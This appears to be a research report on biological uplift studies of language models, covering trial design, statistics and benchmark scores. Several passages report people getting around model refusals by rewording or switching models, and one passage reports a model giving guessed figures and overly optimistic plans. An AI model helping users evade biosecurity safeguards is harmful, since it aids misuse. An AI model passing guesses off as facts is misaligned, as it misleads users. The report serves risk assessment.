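# What biological uplift studies of language models imply for refusing dual-use science questions

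## What does an uplift study measure?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do at a task when they have a language model to help them. Language models answer many biology questions, and a small share of the answers would help someone making a weapon as well as someone making a vaccine. AI companies, research institutes and government bodies therefore run uplift studies in biology to find out whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon. They use the results to help decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs, such as training it to refuse some requests, filters that block or reroute requests, monitoring, and account checks.

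A dual-use question is a scientific question whose answer serves both legitimate research and possible harm. For example, a user might ask a model about laboratory methods for working with a virus. Vaccine researchers often ask such questions, but SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives vaccine methods as an example of knowledge that would also help someone engineering a dangerous virus. (SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation, and BioTIER is its test of which biology questions models refuse.) The model has little to go on beyond the wording of the question, and it must answer in full, answer in part, or refuse.

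Developers handle such questions in different ways. According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, its earlier models either complied fully or refused, depending on how harmful the request looked, while GPT-5 learned to give the most helpful answer it could within safety limits. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the paper behind that change, point out that a model can often answer a biology request safely at a high level, and that the risk comes when the answer is detailed enough to act on. SecureBio would also consider who is asking. Under its scheme, a model should refuse some questions from everybody, answer others only for verified researchers, and always answer ordinary biology questions.

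All of this depends on someone's judgement about which answers would help an attacker. For BioTIER, 15 PhD-level specialists wrote the 542 test questions and reached consensus on them. Their judgement may well be good, but an expert who finds an answer alarming has not observed whether it helps anyone.

### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is how much access to a model improves a person's performance over what they could do without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. They criticize most safety testing for checking only whether a model ever produces dangerous content.

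An answer that looks dangerous can easily provide no uplift. It may repeat what a reader could have found in a textbook or an afternoon of searching, or it may contain an error that a beginner cannot catch. Even a correct answer may be useless to a reader who lacks tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and that is hard to pass on in writing. Conversely, an explanation of why a routine procedure keeps failing looks harmless, but it might help a beginner more than a paragraph that would alarm a biosecurity expert.

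*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes that the model helps. It prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive, zero or negative. Organisations also use "uplift" for different things. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has tied it to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for changes in performance from one model version to the next. The term remains in use, even though measured uplift can be zero or negative.

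### The kinds of evidence

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts biological safety tests into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. Controlled studies take place either on paper and screen or in a physical laboratory. This report counts them separately because the difference matters here, which gives four kinds of evidence.

A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions that testers put to the model, usually with automatic scoring. It is cheap to run, and testers can repeat it on every new model. But nobody uses the model to do a task during the test, so a high score does not show that the model would help anyone do better. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 an OpenAI model was beating 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was still unclear whether a novice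 could use AI to do laboratory work that they could not do before.

In expert red teaming, specialists try to draw harmful material out of a model, or judge the material it produces. Google, for example, asked domain experts whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters. Red teaming is good at finding the worst thing a model will produce. But Vaccaro and colleagues note that it tends to end as soon as the harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely include a baseline of what a motivated person could manage with a search engine. Without that baseline, red teaming can't measure how much the model helps.

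Planning trials do have a baseline, because researchers compare the scores of participants with and without a model as they write a plan or work through problems on a computer. These trials are fairly quick and let participants choose their own route. Their weakness is that a good plan on paper does not guarantee a working result. Several practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) found such tasks highly dubious as stand-ins for realistic threats.

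Hands-on laboratory trials try to measure that missing part, but they are rare because they are slow and expensive. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (LLM stands for large language model). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks on their own. Earlier public laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer, or were short.

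Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) warn in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* against directly comparing estimates across these settings. They recommend that researchers separately measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure.

No ethics board would let volunteers make a weapon, so planning and laboratory trials use proxy tasks, which are harmless but need skills similar to those of a dangerous task. It is hard to tell whether a given proxy is good. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that performance on the proxy predicts performance on similar tasks with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning that it accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in new results. That is a modest threshold, and nobody can test the proxy against the dangerous task itself. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* ("RCT" is short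 for randomised controlled trial), Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run uplift studies. One of them pointed out that finding no uplift along one route to a harmful outcome does not rule it out along untested routes.

### How a trial isolates the model's effect

In a randomised study, chance decides who gets the model. Keener or more experienced people are therefore unlikely to end up mostly in one group, so any large difference in results probably comes from the model.

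The control group does not receive the thing being tested. In most of these trials it is an internet-only control, meaning its members may use search engines and websites but no language model. Hong and colleagues assigned 76 people to this group and 77 to the group with models, and blocked language models for the control group on both the laptops and the network. Four of the 76 still reported occasional AI use, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Drug trials rarely have this problem, since patients in the control group usually can't get the drug at home.

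In blinded grading, the people judging the results do not know which group produced them. Participants can't be blinded, because they can see whether they are talking to a chatbot. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from what they expect AI to do for them, as several researchers told Paskov and colleagues.

The control group in an uplift study sets the baseline for what people could do without the model, and that baseline is getting harder to choose because search engines now have AI built in. McCaslin and colleagues mention that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has for this reason defined its control as "2023 level online resources." Decisions about refusals raise another problem, because a person refused by one company's model can try another company's, or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. SecureBio estimates that open models are only about four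 months behind closed ones. If so, an internet-only control understates what an attacker could do without that company's model, and overstates how much capability the company's refusals could remove.

Results also depend on elicitation, which is how well users or testers draw out a model's abilities. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training with language models before randomisation so that the training could not favour one group, but four hours is not much practice. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested that a complete beginner might show little uplift today and much more after six months of practice. Another complained that people don't distinguish how well users do with a model now from how well they would do a few years after its release.

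### The arithmetic

The share of people who succeed at a task with the internet alone is p(internet), and the share who succeed when they also have a model is p(model). These shares give two measures of uplift.

- Absolute uplift = p(model) − p(internet)
- Risk ratio = p(model) / p(internet)

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 people with access to language models completed the main sequence of tasks, against 5 of 76 with the internet only. The absolute uplift is about −1.4 percentage points and the risk ratio is 0.79. Because only nine people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with language models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

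Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio as the main measure because it has no units and allows comparison across tasks. But it hides the starting point, since a rise from 5% to 15% and a rise from 0.01% to 0.03% are both triplings. Its denominator is also zero when nobody in the control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat the resulting infinite ratio as a sign that the model has given people a wholly new capability, but this seems too quick in a small trial. If each person in a control group of 20 has a true 5% chance of success, all 20 will fail about 36% of the time by chance.

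Neither measure covers refusals, so a third quantity is needed. The refusal effect is how much a model's refusals reduce misuse success, compared with the same model without refusals.

- Refusal effect = p(model without safeguards) − p(model with safeguards)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Three groups of 1,000 people attempt the same harmful task.

| Group (invented numbers) | Success rate | Successes per 1,000 |
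|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 5% | 50 |
| Model without safeguards | 15% | 150 |
| Model that refuses | 12% | 120 |

The unrestricted model has an absolute uplift of 10 points and a risk ratio of 3. A company that saw only these two figures might well conclude that refusals are preventing 100 successes in every 1,000 attempts. They prevent 30. The refusing model still gives 7 points of uplift and a risk ratio of 2.4, perhaps because its users got what they needed from questions it was willing to answer. With different invented numbers in the bottom row, the refusal effect could be zero or the full 10 points, and the first two rows would look exactly the same. (None of these percentages is the chance of an attack, which depends on a good deal more than success at one task.)

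Most real trials have only the first two rows. They compare an unrestricted model with the internet, so they measure what a refusal might prevent and not what it does prevent. There is a sound reason for the design. A developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could become, if somebody finds a way around its safeguards, ought to test it with the safeguards off, and McCaslin and colleagues note that results from safeguarded models alone can make a model look safer than it is. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that many biological evaluations take place before the developer adds its mitigations. In the trial by Hong and colleagues the models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers. (Models can also decline through their training, so "unrestricted" is a matter of degree.)

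The uplift measured with an unrestricted model is best read as an upper limit on how much uplift refusals could prevent. This holds at least for the people and tasks in the trial, assuming that a model that refuses leaves nobody worse off than using the internet alone. A small measured uplift means refusals could prevent little, but a large one doesn't show how much they would prevent.

Filling in the third row requires a large trial. With the invented numbers, a trial would need roughly 140 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 5% and 15%, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. To detect the gap between 15% and 12%, it would need about 2,000 per group. The uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, across all subject areas, had a median of 110 participants in total.

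## What did the 2024 studies find, and what could they have missed?

The first two public trials to compare a language model with an internet-only control appeared in January 2024. The RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, ran one with 45 people, and OpenAI ran the other with 100. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review from December of that year, correctly lists both as finding no statistically significant uplift. How reassuring this is depends on how much uplift the trials could have detected and how often the models answered participants' questions.

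### RAND's attack-planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, describes an experiment in which 12 teams of three people role-played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios, which had different attackers, aims and resources. One scenario was about a doomsday cult, for example, and another was about a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two had the internet plus one of two language models, called LLM A and LLM B. The researchers randomly assigned this access. Teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a detailed plan.

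RAND deliberately did not name the models it tested, so that nobody would draw conclusions about particular products. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) nevertheless write in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an uplift study from Amazon, that RAND tested GPT-4.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored alone first, then met for two days, heard the lowest and highest scorers explain themselves, and scored again. The main result for each plan was a viability score:

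- Viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This is a geometric mean, so a plan with uneven scores gets a lower result than a balanced plan with the same ordinary average. A plan that scores 3 on both counts gets a 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2.

| Viability score | Internet only | Internet + LLM A | Internet + LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
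| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher on average than the internet-only teams, and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower. Across both models, teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower than the internet-only teams, with a p-value of 0.64. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 64% of the time. No team, with or without a model, wrote a plan that the experts rated satisfactory.

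Each entry in the table is a single team, so one unusual team can change the overall result. The internet-only team in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, which may partly explain its low score and why both model teams beat it.

Mouton and colleagues also ran three extra teams on scenario 3, which the table leaves out. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. Both had access to a model, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. The third team, whose members were highly experienced with language models, got the best score, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attribute this to diligent reading of the academic literature, since the team hardly relied on the model for the parts that mattered. The score is also a bit high. The team started late, and only four experts scored its plan, without the group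 discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Who was on a team seems to have mattered much more than whether it had a model.

That makes the study less sensitive, because large differences between teams hide small differences between tools. Although the study had 45 participants, its main comparison rests on only 12 plans, four written without a model and eight with one. The scores in the table give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the models' effect. At the upper end, the models would raise the average plan's score from 3.5 to 4.3, which on RAND's scale still means a plan with multiple flaws.

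Mouton and colleagues say their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, but that is roughly the smallest observed gap that would have been statistically significant. If the models had truly added 1.0 point, a study of this size would have found a significant difference only about half the time. The true effect would have had to be about 1.4 points for the study to have an 80% chance of finding one.

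### OpenAI's research tasks

For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Participants worked alone. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet, and the other half to use the internet plus a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that could not browse the web.

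Each participant did five written research tasks, one for each stage of a biological attack, from the first idea to release. Each task covered a different process and agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a single recipe. Sessions lasted up to five hours, which was enough for all but two people. The biosecurity company Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and marking schemes, and the graders did not know which answers came from people with access to GPT-4.

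Accuracy, on a scale of 1 to 10, measured whether an answer contained the key steps, and completeness whether it contained the details needed to carry them out. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and 0.82 higher on completeness. For students the gains were 0.25 and 0.41. OpenAI saw no clear change in how innovative the answers were, how long people took or how hard they found the tasks.

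Part of the gain in completeness may reflect longer answers rather than greater knowledge. Language models write at length, and people searching the web don't always write down every detail they find.

OpenAI called the improvement with GPT-4 "at most a mild uplift" and said it was not large enough to be conclusive. The gains were under one point on a ten-point scale, and none of the comparisons passed OpenAI's significance tests. OpenAI also did not know what size of gain would be dangerous. It tried treating a score of 8 out of 10 as concerning, and on almost every task more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without, but the differences were not statistically significant. Its staff were surprised by how much dangerous material a web search already turned up. They concluded that a lack of laboratory access and skills was more likely to hold an attacker back than a lack of information.

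### What 25 people per group can detect

A result is "not significant" if chance could plausibly have produced it with no real effect, but it may be equally compatible with a sizeable effect. To tell these possibilities apart, one has to ask how large an effect the trial would probably have detected. Researchers call a trial's chance of detecting a real effect its power, and usually aim for 80%, as in the earlier sample-size example.

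For two groups of n people each, the smallest difference that a trial can detect with 80% power is approximately:

- Detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n) standard deviations

The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread around their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power, and together they make 2.8. With 25 people per group, as in OpenAI's trial, the smallest effect the trial had an 80% chance of detecting is 2.8 × 0.283, or about 0.8 standard deviations. An effect that large would mean that the average person with GPT-4 outscored almost 80% of the people without it.

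Converting this to points requires the standard deviation, which OpenAI does not give in its text, but a footnote lets us calculate an upper limit. According to the footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had run only that one test. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement. With 25 people per group, such a test is significant when the difference exceeds about 0.47 standard deviations. If the footnote refers to the experts' 0.88-point difference, as seems likely, the standard deviation was at most 0.88 / 0.47, or about 1.9 points.

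Then 0.8 standard deviations is at most about 1.5 points on the ten-point scale. If the spread was near that ceiling, the trial could reliably detect only true gains of about 1.5 points or more, and the experts' observed gain was 0.88. The plausible range for the experts' true gain would run from slightly below zero to about 1.9 points, and for the students, if their scores varied as much, from about −0.8 to +1.3. So the students' small average gain is not evidence that GPT-4 gave them little help.

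The tests OpenAI ran were weaker than this. It tested each task separately, and a person's score on one task is noisier than their average over five. It also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, because enough tests will produce a few significant results by luck. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants make 50 tests. If the correction covered all of them, each had to be significant at the 0.1% level, and the detectable difference rises to about 1.2 standard deviations.

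Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing for showing that an effect is small. Researchers decide beforehand on the largest effect they would consider harmless, then check whether the data rule out anything bigger. Neither RAND nor OpenAI did this. A one-sided version of the test, applied to RAND's scores after the fact, would rule out a gain of one point from the models but not half a point. Nobody knows whether half a point matters, and OpenAI acknowledged that the field had no good way to decide.

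Vaccaro and colleagues also convert both results into ratios, 0.94 for RAND and 1.15 for OpenAI. These are ratios of average scores, not risk ratios, so 1.15 does not mean a 15% rise in anyone's chance of success. The ratios also depend partly on where the scale starts, which was 1 in both studies.

### The dispute over OpenAI's statistics

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI had underreported its finding. The Bonferroni correction, he said, is meant for running many unrelated tests without a clear hypothesis, but OpenAI had an obvious one, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate. A single test on all the accuracy scores would have answered the question, and according to OpenAI's own footnote, the result of that test is significant.

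I'd-rather-be-safe reasoning points the same way.

 

OpenAI meant the trial as a tripwire and wrote that missing a real danger could be far worse than raising a false alarm, so a strict correction against false alarms was an odd choice. Vaccaro also recommends lenient corrections in this kind of study, with raw and corrected p-values reported side by side. The only defense of OpenAI's choice is that its write-up doesn't name total accuracy in advance as the test that would count, and corrections guard against picking the winning test afterwards. Marcus proposed a larger trial of experts with one preregistered test and no correction, which seems right.

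Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. Experts with GPT-4 were more likely to score at least 8 out of 10 on each of the five tasks, and Marcus compares this to five coins all landing tails, a 1-in-32 event. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so if chance had put a few of the stronger biologists in the GPT-4 group, they would have raised all five results. Marcus also points out that on one task 4 of 25 experts reached 8 with GPT-4, against 1 of 25 without it, which would make them four times as likely to succeed. But only five people reached that score, and if GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of them would still be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

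Matthew Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both organisations had overstated their results, because they tested planning and finding information but drew conclusions about the risk of an attack. RAND wrote in its press release that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack by a non-state actor, but was much more careful in the report itself, where it wrote that its results "could not disprove the existence of risk." Neither trial involved laboratory work. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory began studying laboratory work with a later model in July 2024, according to *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024).

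Walsh also objected to OpenAI's scoring, which gave participants who missed an early step no credit for later steps in the same category. Somebody who knew nearly everything could therefore score about the same as somebody who knew nothing. OpenAI reasoned that failing a basic step would also stop a real attempt. That is fair for predicting success, but it makes the score an imprecise measure of how much a model taught people. RAND's scoring has a similar problem, because two plans could get the same low score for quite different reasons, and a model might have fixed one but not the other.

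Both organisations acknowledged further limits. Mouton and colleagues doubted whether their volunteers could think like real attackers. OpenAI's students were older and better educated than it had intended, with a median age of 25. Its participants also worked alone for a few hours, whereas an attacker could take months and have help.

### Refusals in the two trials

RAND's teams used models with their safeguards on. The chat logs show that LLM A refused many detailed questions, and one team reported that it had "defaulted to using Google instead." People who search the web instead of using the model are doing roughly what the control group did, so a large difference in their scores would be surprising. LLM B answered more readily, but its users lost time getting around its safeguards and checking its answers.

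RAND's result is a reasonable estimate of what two safeguarded chatbots added to attack planning in the summer of 2023, but the refusals make it a poor estimate of what the models knew. The refusals also weaken Mouton and colleagues' conclusion that planning a biological attack was beyond the models' capabilities. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test a model without guardrails.

The experts in OpenAI's study used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. Their gain of 0.88 points is therefore closer to a measure of what the model could do, and it probably overstates what they would have gained from the public version. By the previous section's reasoning, it also estimates the most that refusals could have taken away from these experts on these tasks. Walsh notes that outside researchers may not have access to modified models like this one, in which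 case the developer has to run the more informative experiment on its own product.

The students had the standard GPT-4, and OpenAI saw them spend a fair amount of time trying to get around its safety mechanisms. It is hard to say how often the model actually refused, because both counts of refusals include technical errors. A simple text search flagged about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. An automated classifier found 28 responses with refusals or errors among students and 17 among experts. The experts' model was built not to refuse, so many of their 17 cases may have been errors, in which case some of the students' 28 probably were too.

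The 0.63-point difference between the experts' 0.88 and the students' 0.25 can't simply be credited to refusals, because experts and students differ in much more than the model they used. Experts may ask better questions, and OpenAI found that theirs were more detailed. The difference could also easily be noise in groups this small. OpenAI had no group of experts using the ordinary, refusing GPT-4, so it could not measure the effect of refusals.

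Together, the two trials make it unlikely that 2023 chatbots improved written attack planning by more than about two points on a ten-point scale. They do not rule out a moderate gain, particularly among experts using a model that does not refuse, and they do not show how much later models help. RAND itself later published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argues that newer models do raise the risk and that flawed safety assessments had created a false sense of security.

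## What do expert-level scores on virology tests show?

Much of the evidence that models have become more dangerous since 2023 comes from question benchmarks. On one of the most widely used, the Virology Capabilities Test, the latest models score more than twice as high as virologists. These scores are a good reason to refuse virology questions only if people who aren't virologists can use the models' ability. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models and supplies data for training them, studied this with SecureBio by giving beginners the same kind of questions.

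### How the test works

Researchers mainly from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the test in April 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, it measures how well an AI system can troubleshoot complex virology procedures. Virologists wrote the 322 questions and reviewed one another's work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the test-taker has to work out what went wrong or what to do next.

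SecureBio limited the questions to methods with dual-use potential, leaving out general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous. According to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks scores on the test, the answers are meant to be hard to find by searching the web. This makes the test more informative about uplift than a quiz on textbook facts.

Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. Someone who flipped a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right 1 time in 16 and a ten-statement question right 1 time in 1,024.

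The experts answered only questions in their own specialties. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each and could use any resource, including the internet, except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%. That is low for specialists, but much of the shortfall comes from the marking, because experts got credit only if they judged every statement in a question correctly. If an expert judged each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all five right would be 0.74⁵, or about 22%.

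### How models score

OpenAI's o3, the model that beat 94% of the experts, was the best when the test came out and scored 43.8%.

Newer models do better. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, and SecureBio found that it beat every expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had earlier. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model about 54%. In September 2026 Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 59% for Claude Mythos 5 and 55% for Claude Opus 5. Differences of a few points between models mean little, because Anthropic had just updated its software for running the test, and under the old version Opus 5 had outscored Mythos 5, 59% to 56%.

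Models that people can download and run themselves can also score high. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces an open-weight model, includes results from the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. SecureBio modelled this test on the virology one but focused it on pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. Every model in the report's comparison scored between 48.3% and 61%, against 31% for experts.

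Anthropic considers a virology score notable once it reaches the experts' average. Every model mentioned here scores far above that average, so the threshold no longer distinguishes between them.

### What happened when beginners used the models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of tasks, with either several language models or only the internet. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology worked through the question sets over two months, alternating between working with and without models so that a few especially able people would not skew the comparison. Another 47 people, with science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience, took on longer computer-based tasks. They were randomly assigned to work with or without models,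 and the longest task had a 13-hour limit.

The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. It compares successes per failure in the two groups, and it is larger than the risk ratio, which compares their success rates. The controls succeeded about 5% of the time and the novices with models a little over 17%, an absolute uplift of about 12 percentage points and a risk ratio of about 3.5.

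On the virology test, controls scored 5.1%, novices with models 27.7%, and experts in this study 22.2%. On the human pathogen test, controls scored 10.4%, novices with models 41.3%, and experts 31.0%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The exception was a test of basic molecular biology methods, where experts scored 32.5% and novices with models 25.3%.

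The experts had at most half an hour per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. Given the same time, the experts might have scored highest on all four. But extra time doesn't explain the gap between the two groups of novices, who had the same limit. Novices without models hardly improved as they kept working, while those with models improved on most of the benchmarks.

These percentages come from small samples. About two people answered each of the 60 virology questions, one with models and one without, so the virology result is roughly 17 correct answers with models and 3 without. The gap is too large to be luck, but all the answers came from the same ten people. Some participants had also tested language models before, so they were probably better at using them than most beginners.

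On the 13-hour task, which was to design a virology procedure in several stages, people with models instead did worse than controls, scoring 53.4% against 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave both groups the published paper the task was based on, so nobody had to find it. If so, much of the models' help on the other tasks came from finding and sorting information, which would matter less to somebody who already had the right sources. But only about 15 people did this task. By the formula used earlier for OpenAI's trial, a comparison of two groups of seven or eight can reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.4 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a sizeable benefit.

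### Why the models did better alone

On most of the benchmarks, the models scored higher alone than novices did with their help. The scores were 49.2% against 25.3% on the molecular biology test and 60.5% against 42.2% on LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology research. Some of this gap may come from comparing novices with the best single model, which they could not have identified in advance. However, novices with models matched the average model on the human pathogen test and beat even the best one on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields.

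Zhang and colleagues think most participants used the models badly. Most participants wrote in their notes that they had checked the models' answers, and about half were unsure which model to believe when the answers differed. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This makes sense, since a person who would get 5% right alone is poorly placed to overrule a model that would get 40%.

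The table below compares the virology scores. The last column again simplifies by treating each question as five statements, each judged independently. The comparison is only rough, because the novices answered 60 of the questions and the experts answered only those in their own specialties.

| Who answered | Virology score | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, internet only | 5% | 55% |
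| Experts, internet only | 22% | 74% |
| Novices with 2025 models | 28% | 77% |
| o3 alone (April 2025) | 44% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 alone (April 2026) | 52% | 88% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone (September 2026) | 58% | 90% |

Seen this way, the novices without models were doing only slightly better than guessing, and the novices with models were about level with the experts. Strict marking also makes the gap between experts and the newest models look larger. Going from the experts' 74% on single statements to the models' 90% is a real improvement, but it sounds less dramatic than a score 2.6 times as high. Strict marking can still be defended, because somebody who finds only one of the two faults in an experiment still has a failed experiment. The uplift doesn't depend on strict marking, since novices with models also did better when Zhang and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers.

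### What the participants said about refusals

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. They conclude that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

Nobody asked the participants directly about refusals. They wrote a paragraph or so after each task, and one suggested topic was any time a model had been unhelpful or frustrating. A language model then labelled these notes, and one label was for trouble with safety filters. The 89.6% are the participants whose notes never received that label, including anyone who ran into a refusal but didn't mention it.

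The percentage matches 69 out of 77, and the other figures for this group also fit a total of 77. Only 57 people took part in the whole study, so the analysis probably counted some of them more than once. Another label, for refusals by a language model, appears in the notes of 22% of the controls, who had no model. Either the labelling was unreliable or that label covered something else.

Even if the figure is right, it comes mostly from questions that models don't usually refuse. The virology test leaves out overtly hazardous material, and GPT-5.5 refused none of its questions when SecureBio ran the model with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. Some models did refuse more sensitive material. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the human pathogen test, and when Zhang and colleagues ran four models on the 13-hour task without human help, two of them refused most or all of the prompts.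 The participants could switch models, though, so a refusal was only a small obstacle if another model would answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone handled a third of their messages.

The study can't measure the effect of refusals, because no group used the same models with their refusals removed. The models kept their safeguards, so the 12 points are the uplift that remained after any refusals. The refusals of mid-2025 therefore left beginners with a considerable advantage on this kind of question.

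### From a right answer to a working experiment

A high score means danger only if the user asks the right question, the model answers it correctly, and the user recognises the correct answer and acts on it successfully.

The virology score accurately measures only whether the model answers a fixed set of questions correctly. The question writers have already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant details and written them down clearly.

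The novice study hardly tests whether people can ask the right question, because the researchers supplied the questions. In about 80% of cases, participants' notes showed them asking a model for the answer outright, which they could do by pasting in the question and the list of statements. A beginner in a laboratory has no such list, may not notice a problem until much later, and may then describe it to a model without the one detail needed to diagnose it.

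The novice study does test whether people recognise a right answer, and the participants were not very good at it. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time and the controls about 35%. Models made people more accurate and somewhat better at judging their own accuracy.

Anthropic saw something similar when it had specialists and non-specialists try out Claude Mythos 5.1. The model gave optimistic plans and some figures that turned out to be guesses, and it readily revised them when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it caught the errors more often, while the others carried them forward. An error that would lose one mark on a multiple-choice test can waste weeks in a laboratory.

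Neither the virology test nor the novice study measures whether people can act on the answers. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues covers both getting answers and acting on them, and in that trial novices with models did no better than the controls.

### How seriously to take the scores

The best argument for taking these scores seriously is that unaided beginners get stuck on troubleshooting. General instructions are easy to find, but they rarely explain why a particular attempt failed, and people have traditionally had to ask someone experienced. The novices without models scored about 5% on the virology test with an hour and a half and the whole internet available, and one wrote that the material they found was far too complex for them to understand. If a chatbot can stand in for the experienced colleague, it removes a real obstacle. OpenAI says in *Preparing for future AI capabilities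 in biology* that detailed troubleshooting guidance for laboratory work can be risky in the wrong hands, and that by default it trains its models to keep answers to the public at a high level.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, compares the three benchmarks that AI companies used most. It finds the virology test substantially more informative than the other two because it is aimed at tacit knowledge, while LAB-Bench relies on published information and the WMDP benchmark often reads like a science quiz. Ho and Berg still hesitate to infer uplift from any test of this kind. They consider a poor score good evidence that a model poses little extra risk, but a high score ambiguous.

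The scores are ambiguous because of what the questions leave out. The questions are short and have fixed answers, while laboratory problems can last weeks and have several causes at once. They involve no physical work, so they can't measure the manual part of tacit knowledge. They also don't test whether a person could get access to a suitable laboratory, which is expensive to equip and hard to assemble unnoticed. Ho and Berg think sceptics overrate manual skill at least somewhat, since virologists discussing the risk don't rank it above other obstacles. They also point out that many people already have access to laboratories, but agree that trials with physical work would probably be needed to settle the matter.

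The low absolute rates are a weaker objection than they look. A novice who gets 17% of the questions right would almost certainly fail at a project that needs many correct answers in a row. But the marking was strict, and a person with a real problem can try one suggestion after another. The rate also comes from mid-2025 models and from users who got less out of them than the models could give. Users would close part of that gap simply by trusting the models more, at least on questions like these. Models have also improved since then, from 44% to nearly 60% on the virology test.

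Deferring completely to a better model would help a beginner most with answering questions and least with asking them, because the beginner still has to tell the model what is happening in the dish.

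## What have AI developers' own uplift trials found?

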